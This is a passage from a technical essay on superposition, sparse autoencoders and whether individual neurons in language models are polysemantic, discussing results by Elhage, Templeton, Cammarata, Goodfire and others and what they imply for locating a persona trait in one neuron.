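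Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved both results for features that are either on or off. The readout succeeds if it is positive for exactly the active features. The $d/\log n$ result holds with high probability for random sets of active features, if the directions are spread evenly and have low overlaps. The $\sqrt{d}$ result holds for every set of active features, if the directions' overlaps are all the same size. For directions with random coordinates, the guarantee is slightly weaker, of order $\sqrt{d/\log n}$.

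With a million features and 4,096 dimensions, $d/\log n$ is about 300 and $\sqrt{d}$ is 64, leaving out constants that can be large. If a million directions with equal overlaps existed in 4,096 dimensions, the exact worst-case limit would be 32 active features. The theorem for random sets, with its constants included and a 99% chance of success, guarantees only about 16. That guarantee must be quite loose, since random sets can hardly be harder than the worst case.

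A smaller example, with 50 features in 25 dimensions and every overlap either 1/7 or −1/7, shows the gap between typical and worst cases. With three features active, the readout is at most 3/7 for an inactive feature and at least 5/7 for an active one, so a threshold between those values always separates them. With four active, the readout can be as high as 4/7 for an inactive feature and as low as 4/7 for an active one, so no threshold works in every case. Yet Ivanitskiy and colleagues show a set of six active features that the readout recovers without error.

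Someone who controls the input can deliberately look for the bad cases. Elhage and colleagues calculated the most damaging change to the input of their toy networks, limiting its size to a tenth of the average input's. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes.

According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every set of $k$ active features needs a width that grows nearly as $k^2$. A program that searches for the sparsest explanation of $h$ can work with a width of order $k\log(n/k)$ if the directions are suitable. A neuron can't run such a search, since it only takes dot products and applies one nonlinear step. The ReLU readout seems the fairest of the three for judging what a model can itself use.

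### What training does with too few dimensions

So far the directions have been chosen by hand, but Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training also produces such arrangements. Earlier researchers had suspected this, but theirs was the first clear demonstration, and most current discussion of superposition starts from it.

Their networks compute $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$ and learn to reproduce their own input. The input is artificial, so the features are known. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance $I_i$, which sets how heavily errors on it count:

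$$L = \sum_{f}\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$$

When exactly one feature is active, at strength 1, the loss summed over the possible choices of that feature splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$$

The left part falls as the network represents more features. The right part is the penalty for interference, and it is zero for any overlap that is negative or that the bias cancels. In a network without the ReLU, negative overlaps add as much to the penalty as positive ones, and representing more features than dimensions never gives a net benefit.

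A network with five features and two dimensions represented more of the features when they were active less often. When they were always active, the two most important features had a dimension each, and the network did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five in a pentagon. A network with 20 features and five dimensions behaved similarly. As its features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions before the most important ones did.

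In the on/off example with two features, importance affects whether sharing a dimension is better than dropping a feature. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance $I$. Sharing the dimension gives a loss of $(1+I)p^2$, and dropping the less important feature gives a loss of $p$ times its importance. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing gives the lower loss only when $p$ is below about 9%. Above that, the network does better to drop the second feature. If the second feature is ten times as important, the threshold is the same, but above it the network does better to drop the first. The trained networks also had sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension, and giving it a dimension of its own.

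To measure the sharing, Elhage and colleagues define the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with no overlaps scores 1, a feature in an opposite pair ½, and one in a pentagon ⅖. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions, corresponding to pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. "Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that these shapes may be partly a quirk of the set-up. This looks right, because Shi and colleagues describe a similar toy model with a different loss in which large, unstructured groups of features share dimensions instead.

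Whether features share a dimension depends on whether they occur together. The networks tended to represent features that were always active together in perpendicular directions, and features that were never active together in opposite directions. When there were too few dimensions, the networks sometimes merged two features that occurred together into one direction halfway between them, losing the difference between the two.

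### What the hidden neurons did

None of these networks has neurons in the strict sense, because their hidden layers are linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks that apply a ReLU to each hidden unit. In one experiment, they had networks represent ten features of decreasing importance with five neurons. They trained 1,000 networks for each setting and kept the best.

| How often each feature is active | What the five neurons represent |
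| --- | --- |
| At least 50% of the time | Five features, with one neuron each |
| 20–50% | Three features with one neuron each, and three more that share two neurons |
| 15% | Two features with one neuron each, and five that share three neurons |
| 12% | One feature with its own neuron, and six that share four neurons |
| 5–8% | Eight features that share all five neurons |
| At most 4% | Ten features, each represented by a pair of neurons |

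The bottom row is a standard example of a distributed code. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. The top row is a local code, and the rows in between contain both kinds of neuron in the same layer.

This experiment has a weakness that its designers point out. Copying the input doesn't require a nonlinear step, so the hidden ReLU is only an obstacle, and training produced networks that bypassed it where possible. In a better test, the network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. The direct method takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features.

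When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 3%, a few neurons each served many unimportant features, and at 0.1% all the neurons were highly polysemantic. In between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from its main feature, so someone who named it from those alone would mistake it for a dedicated neuron. Features with dedicated neurons tended to be the most important ones.

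Elhage and colleagues worked out how one of these networks limits interference between computations that share neurons. One neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so it adds the correct 1 to A's output but also a spurious 4 to B's. When B is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, so it adds the correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. Nearly all the interference is therefore from A to B. A second neuron suppresses B's output whenever A would disturb it, and the final ReLU removes what is left.

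It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models, as Elhage and colleagues say. The toy features are independent of each other, and the experimenters decided in advance what counts as a feature.

### Why computing takes more width than storing

In superposition, a layer can store $n$ on/off features in a width proportional to $\log n$, provided the number of active features has a fixed limit. For a million features, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, though the constant of proportionality can be large. But a model also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, such as "the speaker is a detective and is being sarcastic", and this requires more width.

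Shi and colleagues set out a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) that uses a counting argument to give a lower bound on the width a network needs to compute new features. Suppose a network must compute $m$ new features, each of which is on when two particular input features are both on. The outputs can appear in $m!$ orders, and each order is a different task. An architecture that can perform any of these tasks needs about $m\log m$ bits in its weights to tell them apart. A network of width $d$ with a fixed number of layers has about $d^2$ weights, each holding a fixed number of bits, so $d$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$. For a million new features this is about 4,500, again ignoring constants, compared with 20 for storing them. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this minimum when at most two inputs are on.

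The result applies to architectures that must be able to perform any task in the family, but one particular task may need much less. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes, for every pair of inputs, whether both are on. Each neuron reads a random selection of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of its inputs are on. The output for a pair is the average of all the neurons that read both inputs, so it depends on many neurons, none of which is dedicated to that pair.

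The evidence on whether training finds codes like this is mixed. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handles 50 perfectly and ignores the rest. They concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features into the target, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. On the corrected task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that a network trained on squared error handled only half the features. When they trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another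 feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tried. So training can produce a distributed code for computation, but in this task whether it did depended on the loss function.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the directions

In a real model, researchers can observe $h$ for as many tokens as they like, but they don't know $W$ or $f$. Standard methods such as principal component analysis return at most $d$ directions, which is fewer than the assumed number of features. A sparse autoencoder allows many more directions and relies on sparsity to find the right ones.

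In the pentagon example, if only one feature is active at a time, every activation lies on one of five rays. A list of those five directions can describe each activation with a single active entry, while a list of the plane's two axes usually needs both. Preferring descriptions with few active entries therefore favours the pentagon's five directions.

In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an activation vector $x$ first goes through an encoder, which computes the strength of each latent:

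$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

A decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat x = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the latent's direction and $c$ a constant vector. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i\rVert$$

averaged over many tokens. The left term penalises bad reconstructions, and the right term penalises active latents. The encoder has the same form as the ReLU readout above, except that its reading vector $e_i$ can differ from the direction $d_i$. This lets it partly cancel interference from neighbours.

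Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each reconstructed at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. The sparsity penalty used in training also makes active latents too weak. Some later designs replace it by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token.

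### Where sparse autoencoders go wrong

A larger autoencoder often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. The narrower latents may be finer features that the model uses, but splitting can also lower the loss when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) in which the data consisted of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, and so had only two features. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed list of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best possible list of two. The number of latents is therefore a poor guide to the number of features, and 12 million live latents in Claude don't show that the model has 12 million features.

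The penalty can also make a latent inactive where its feature is present. Suppose that one direction stands for "begins with S" and another, perpendicular to it, for the word "short". An autoencoder with one latent for each activates both on "short". It can lower the penalty by having the "short" latent carry both directions and switching the S latent off for that word, which gives the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this failure, called absorption, in Google's Gemma 2 2B. A latent that was generally good at detecting words beginning with S was inactive on "short", and removing the latent for "short" damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. Absorption occurs even with perpendicular directions, so it doesn't show whether the model uses superposition. But because of it, a trait can be present when the latent named after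 it is inactive.

Repeated training runs don't always find the same latents. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two autoencoders with 3,072 latents each from different random starting points, and 94% of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other, but other training objectives gave different latents on each run. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. As a group, the unstable latents span much the same subspace in each run, so the runs differ largely in how the autoencoder divides that subspace into single directions.

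Korznikov and colleagues (2026) report the most awkward result. They trained autoencoders with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values, or with the decoder's directions allowed to move only slightly from where they started. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a written description predicts when a latent activates, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a named concept from one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing a fact by changing latents. In another experiment, with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, two common designs reconstructed about two thirds of the variance but found only three of the directions. A third design found nearly all of them.

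Autoencoders still have some value, since the parts that weren't frozen learned from the model, and some tests do distinguish partly frozen autoencoders from fully trained ones. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues tried to change which name the model would fill in by editing a few latents, and an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. But a latent may not be one of the directions the model itself uses, even if it has a convincing description and changes the model's output as expected.

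## Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

Neurons are an alternative for anyone who distrusts sparse autoencoders, because they are already in the model and don't depend on how a second network's training turned out. Researchers largely gave up on them around 2023 because so many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to, or contributed, several unrelated things. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that this was mostly a mistake. The dispute matters for the Holmes neuron because a neuron that stands for both Holmes and combination locks would be a poor control for a persona, since changing its activation would affect both.

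### Deciding whether a neuron is polysemantic

Whether a neuron mixes concepts depends on how broadly a concept is defined. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron activated strongly for lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Lipstick and boars have no obvious common feature, but clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge. The second neuron may therefore represent two concepts rather than three, or only one if the dials and birds share a feature that nobody has noticed yet.

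Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire argue that seemingly unrelated responses often turn out to share a regularity once one knows what the neuron computes. That is reasonable, but it gives no rule for when to stop looking for one, and a determined reader can find a theme in almost any list. Even an honest count of a neuron's concepts depends on small decisions. One of Cammarata's examples is whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one concept or two.

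Weak activations also make it hard to tell whether a neuron mixes concepts. Suppose that in every 100,000 tokens a neuron activates once at strength 10, for Holmes, and 100 times at strength 1, for assorted other things. Someone who looks only at the strongest activations will find a Holmes neuron, while someone who samples active tokens at random will find the other things 99% of the time. The other things also account for ten times as much total activation as Holmes. A cut-off that keeps the top 1% of active tokens includes only Holmes, while one that keeps everything above 5% of the maximum strength includes all the other things too. Cammarata opposes using one standard cut-off for all neurons, and reports that including weaker activations tends to add related things rather than make a neuron impossible to interpret.

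Whether a neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts can also depend on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. The "John" neuron is polysemantic by its inputs, which include text about a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the same name in both cases. Similarly, a tool that used only the text before each activation labelled some activations of Cammarata's Titanic neuron as unrelated, but some of these came just before the word "boat".

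Finally, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. A neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated job on its negative side therefore counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one main job on each side, and many of those could still have two jobs in total. The distinction matters little for some neurons. Shone and Dunlap note that the gate of the "John" neuron is open only when its activation is negative, so one pole accounts for nearly all of the neuron's effect.

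### Why a neuron might be polysemantic

Superposition is the best-known explanation for why a neuron would respond to unrelated concepts. A layer that represents more features than it has neurons can use one neuron for several features that rarely occur together, so which features share a neuron is close to arbitrary. Knowing that a neuron responds to lipstick would not help predict that it also responds to boars.

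But a neuron can be polysemantic without any overlap between features, as when two perpendicular features lie halfway between the axes of two neurons. The neurons compute

$$a = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt2}$$

so both respond to both features. Yet $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ gives back $f_1$ exactly, and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ gives back $f_2$. The network has lost nothing, and a different choice of axes would make both units monosemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats polysemanticity as a consequence of this freedom to choose coordinates.

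This can't be the whole explanation for MLP neurons, because the nonlinear step acts on each one separately. If both neurons have a ReLU and only $f_2$ is on, at strength 1, then $a$ is 0.71, but the ReLU changes $b$ from −0.71 to zero. Both readouts are now ½, exactly as if both features were on at half strength. Rotating features away from the neurons therefore loses information, so training favors lining them up with the neurons. The same work acknowledges that nonlinear functions concentrate meaning in individual neurons to some extent, but says that some polysemantic neurons remain.

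*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, lists two more ways a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. It may represent features nonlinearly, so that a neuron has, for example, a medium activation for cats and a high one for cars. Or the representation may be compositional, with no separate features to find. If a layer stored numbers in binary, the unit for the last digit would be on for all odd numbers, but a list of its strongest inputs, such as 3, 17 and 941, would look random.

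Polysemanticity can also be an accident of training. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that two features can end up on the same neuron even when there are plenty of neurons for all of them. At the random start of training, some neuron will happen to be slightly aligned with two features, and training can then strengthen both links instead of breaking one. As a rough guide, if each of $n$ features settles on one of $m$ neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

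$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features would share a neuron by chance, even though nine in ten neurons would be unused. These pairs should differ between training runs that start from different random weights.

Cammarata favours an explanation called "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and adds related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might well call it polysemantic, because "iy" and "do it yourself" seem unrelated, but someone who had watched it train would see why each was added.

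For a persona, growth is the most benign of these causes because an experimenter could guess its side effects beforehand. If a Holmes neuron had grown to include related concepts, increasing its activation might also bring in Watson or Victorian London. Side effects from superposition or an accident of training could involve any concept.

### How neurons lost their reputation

Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons in recurrent networks, a kind of language model that came before transformers, that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. Nobody had trained the networks to have such neurons. By 2019, Dalvi and colleagues had automated part of the search by training a linear probe for a concept and using its weights to identify the neurons that mattered most.

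The best-known counterexample is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. (InceptionV1's neurons are units in convolutional layers rather than in an MLP, but the question is the same.) *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and others, also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. The team interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it, and called this superposition. In InceptionV1's last layer, almost none of the neurons were easy to interpret.

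Evidence from language models seemed to confirm that neurons mix unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". For that study, a rater scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to describe each neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and to predict the neuron's activations from that description. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

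A year later, Templeton and colleagues manually inspected 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and 50 random latents of a sparse autoencoder. They found the neurons much less interpretable, as they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. A further comparison of 100 neurons with 100 latents had the same result.

Some work from early 2026 still supports the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) sorts a layer of about 3,070 neurons by role and finds only 27 that can be understood individually, all of which help route information. It classes roughly 3,040 others as entangled and suggests that they store knowledge in a distributed form. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits each neuron's activations into small semantic components, groups these into modes, and refines a description of each mode by checking it against the neuron's activations.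 These descriptions matched real activations better than those from methods that write a single description in one pass, and they captured meanings that the single descriptions had missed. The results show that short labels hide polysemanticity, but also that a list of a neuron's modes can describe it fairly well.

### Cammarata's second look at the image model

Cammarata now thinks that the famous vision examples were errors. The argument about the car circuit is that if the network stores a car in a combination of dog neurons, some later neuron ought to read that combination, and none does. Without such a neuron, the car's effect on the dog neurons is just ordinary composition. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit with the same structure, so the field had relied on one example for six years. This is good evidence about the car circuit, and it carries some weight because Cammarata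 helped find that circuit. It doesn't show that other networks lack such circuits, because few people may have looked for them.

The retraining experiments give more direct evidence about why the neurons were hard to interpret. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements from later years, which help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. This should not have happened if the cause had been too few neurons in the layer. Cammarata concludes that architectural problems had made the late layers overflow, and that weak tools made the result look worse than it was.

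Cammarata then trained versions of the improved model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. In a small version, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific cars. So a network with too few neurons can represent concepts in less detail instead of combining unrelated ones in the same neuron. The toy networks in Elhage and colleagues' work sometimes similarly merged two features that occurred together, but they also put unrelated features in the same neuron. Cammarata hardly ever sees this in the improved image model.

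An image classifier has a much easier task than a language model and needs far fewer rare facts. The toy experiments predict that mainly rare features share neurons, so a classifier may be a poor place to look for sharing. The person judging whether neurons are legible is also arguing for a particular view, which may bias the judgement. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has put the retrained model online for others to browse.

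### Neurons in current language models

Cammarata audited samples of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters.

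The 90% figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because almost everything about the measurement changed. The 2023 figure came from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and the methods for describing neurons have improved a great deal since. The 2023 score also measured how well a description predicted a neuron's activations, while the audit counts how many jobs a neuron has, and a neuron can have one job that nobody manages to describe well. Cammarata included an overall figure mainly because early reviewers wanted one, and warns against relying on it.

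*David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises two further claims from the essay: layers of a network seemed to stay interpretable when Cammarata forced them down to very few neurons, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons that already existed. If the second claim is generally true, much of the work on autoencoders was unnecessary. Templeton and colleagues had noted that training their autoencoder would not have been particularly useful if its latents only reflected single neurons in earlier layers, but their comparison of latents and neurons in Claude suggested that this was not the case.

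#### How few neurons a task needs

Arora and colleagues had already challenged the case for autoencoders with a test that didn't require anyone to judge what a neuron means. They compared how many neurons and how many autoencoder latents Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each version, they used 300 sentence pairs to estimate which neurons mattered and another 40 to test the selection.

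Let $m$ be how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one. For a chosen set of neurons $C$, they set all the other neurons to their average activation and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron at its average. If the whole model scores 5, the fully averaged one 0, and the chosen neurons alone 4.5, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, setting the chosen neurons to their averages and leaving the rest alone. If the set is complete, that should bring the score down to the level of the fully averaged model.

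About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, and that count treats the same neuron at two different tokens as two. When the team used a standard method for estimating which neurons matter, autoencoder latents still needed slightly smaller sets. The gap closed when they used RelP instead, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations while it traces an effect backwards. They used RelP only to choose the neurons and ran the tests on the original model.

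So neurons are about as good as latents for describing how this model makes a verb agree, and using them avoids the errors of a learned reconstruction. But the result doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has only one meaning, because the test would not detect a neuron that helps with plural verbs here and does something unrelated elsewhere. Even a choice as simple as "is" or "are" involved 200 neurons rather than one. In a second task, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The team found small sets of neurons for the separate steps and could change the model's answer by steering them.

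#### Whether the weak activations matter

Tigges and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses the weak activations that make neurons look as if they mix unrelated concepts. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the average loss had been 2, this rise would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6% of its value.

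This shows that most neurons can be off at any given moment without much harm. It is less informative about a single neuron's range of meanings, because the cut-off ranks neurons against each other on one token. A neuron's weak response to a concept could still pass the cut-off on tokens where other neurons are less active. Better evidence on this question is that neurons had most of their effect on later parts of the model when their activations were above their own 97th percentile or below their 3rd.

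To count a neuron's functions, the team traced what activates it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these paths into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Where several mattered, there were few enough to describe. This method improves on judging whether two texts are alike because it measures whether the network treats them alike. But that is a different question, so a neuron could count as having one mode because later neurons always use its output in the same way, even if it responds to texts that no reader would group together.

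The team then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model that had only the description could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's activations token by token where they were strong. Switching the neuron off and substituting the predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. New texts written from the descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

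The token-by-token test seems the most demanding of these. Random text is an easy comparison because even a description as vague as "legal language" would rule out most of it. None of the tests requires a neuron to have only one meaning. The short description "lipstick and wild boars" would predict the ResNet50 neuron very well. The tests show that people can describe neurons and then predict their activity, and Tigges and colleagues claim little more than that. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

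#### What neurons contribute

Shone and Dunlap, working on a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used a tool called the J-lens to interpret what a neuron's output vector adds. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

The figure is so low partly because the test counts a neuron as mixing unrelated concepts only if its fixed output vector combines them. The "John" neuron passes easily, although it is used for two subjects that share only a name. Using one neuron to control a persona could still fail in a way this test doesn't cover. If a neuron adds "John" for many unrelated reasons, increasing its activation will not give the later layers any information about which John is meant.

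The most obvious way around this result would be for the same vector to mean different things in different layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This finding makes experiments that change a neuron's activation easier to interpret, because the neuron's output will mean much the same thing in most of the layers that receive it.

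### Objections to the reappraisal

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Seventeen of the models were dense, which means every token uses every neuron. Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size in every family.

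| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If larger models divide broad concepts into finer ones, as Cammarata found in image models, they should have more neurons active at a time, so these numbers don't show that the neurons are polysemantic. They do show that a sparse set of neurons can still be very large. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description, the full account of a single token would be longer than most books. Goodfire's 7.8% also can't be applied to a dense model such as Qwen3-8B, since related models needed a much larger share.

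inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% was too low for Goodfire's own model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that handles every token, and Goodfire's test left it untouched. Counting those neurons too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If one ranks all the neurons together, it can stay within the same loss with 12%. That is still fairly sparse, so the correction weakens the claim without overturning it.

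Their point about routers may be more serious. Neurons in an expert look unusually selective, but if the expert receives mostly legal text, its neurons have little chance to activate for anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. They have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. The objection doesn't apply to Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, because dense models don't have routers. For that audit, inneratom-ai plan to label neurons and check the 90% figure directly in a separate study.

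Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work which found that the explanation of a neuron can also change with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks which texts were used, because a theory of a network is most valuable on inputs that are new to the network. testingthewaters proposes tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave oddly, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and system prompts (the hidden instructions that set up a chatbot). The post also includes a simple standard, that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

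Of the items on that list, system prompts matter most for personas, because developers usually use them to tell a model who it is. Even if a neuron's strongest activations in ordinary web text all concern Victorian detectives, the neuron might do something else when the system prompt is "You are Sherlock Holmes".

### Where superposition could still be

A model can have both clean neurons and superposition if they are in different places. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, at least in a well-trained model near capacity. Superposition in both places would produce too much interference, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The residual stream also needs compression far more than the neurons do.

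Qwen3-8B illustrates that last reason. Its residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and 442,368 neurons write to it, or 108 per coordinate. At most 4,096 of their output vectors could be mutually perpendicular. If every neuron were perfectly monosemantic, the stream would therefore have to hold many of their contributions in superposition, with overlapping directions, unless a large share of the neurons wrote the same things.

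This may also explain why Cammarata saw such different things from Templeton and colleagues, who trained their autoencoders on Claude's residual stream. No single coordinate is special there, and a method for separating overlapping directions is useful whatever the neurons are like. This doesn't explain why the neurons Templeton and colleagues inspected by hand looked so messy. The remaining possible explanations for that are the choice of texts, the weak activations or the habit of judging neurons by their inputs.

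Linsefors uses one measurement to argue that neurons don't each have many unrelated functions. VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, yielded fewer active components than neurons in the MLPs. If each neuron had many unrelated functions, we would expect more components. But the number of latents in an autoencoder turned out to be a poor guide to the number of features, and the number of components could be too. The toy experiments on computing with too few neurons don't settle the question either, because whether training produced a distributed code depended on the loss function.

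Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests how a model can know more facts than it has neurons, even if no neuron represents unrelated concepts. They found that the many neurons behind a single fact generally represented concepts related to it. The fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel, for example, might involve neurons for the Bible, for authorship and for "John", each of which would also help with thousands of other facts. This is a distributed code in Hinton and colleagues' sense, even though a person could interpret every neuron in it.

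## From superposition to distributed traits, premise by premise

The usual argument against a Holmes neuron doesn't rest on any experiment with Holmes. It starts from how much a model has to represent, and it has four premises:

1. A model represents far more features than a layer has neurons.
2. Most features are rarely active, so it costs little to let their directions overlap.
3. Features that share dimensions do not line up with single neurons.
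4. A trait is a feature like any other.

The premises would imply that a trait normally involves many neurons. Elhage and colleagues proposed something like premises 1 to 3 for features in general, and premise 4 applies them to personas. Premise 4 is probably the weakest, but the conclusion can hold without it.

### Do features outnumber neurons?

Nobody has counted a language model's features, and the count would depend heavily on how "feature" is defined. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. If every function of the input is a feature, the number is practically unlimited and premise 1 is trivially true. If only properties that people can understand are features, the count leaves out anything a model has discovered and people haven't. They mostly rely on a third definition, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.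 They admit that this is slightly circular. Oddly, it also makes Holmes a feature only if some network, perhaps a much larger one, would have a Holmes neuron. The disagreement would then be about whether today's models are large enough.

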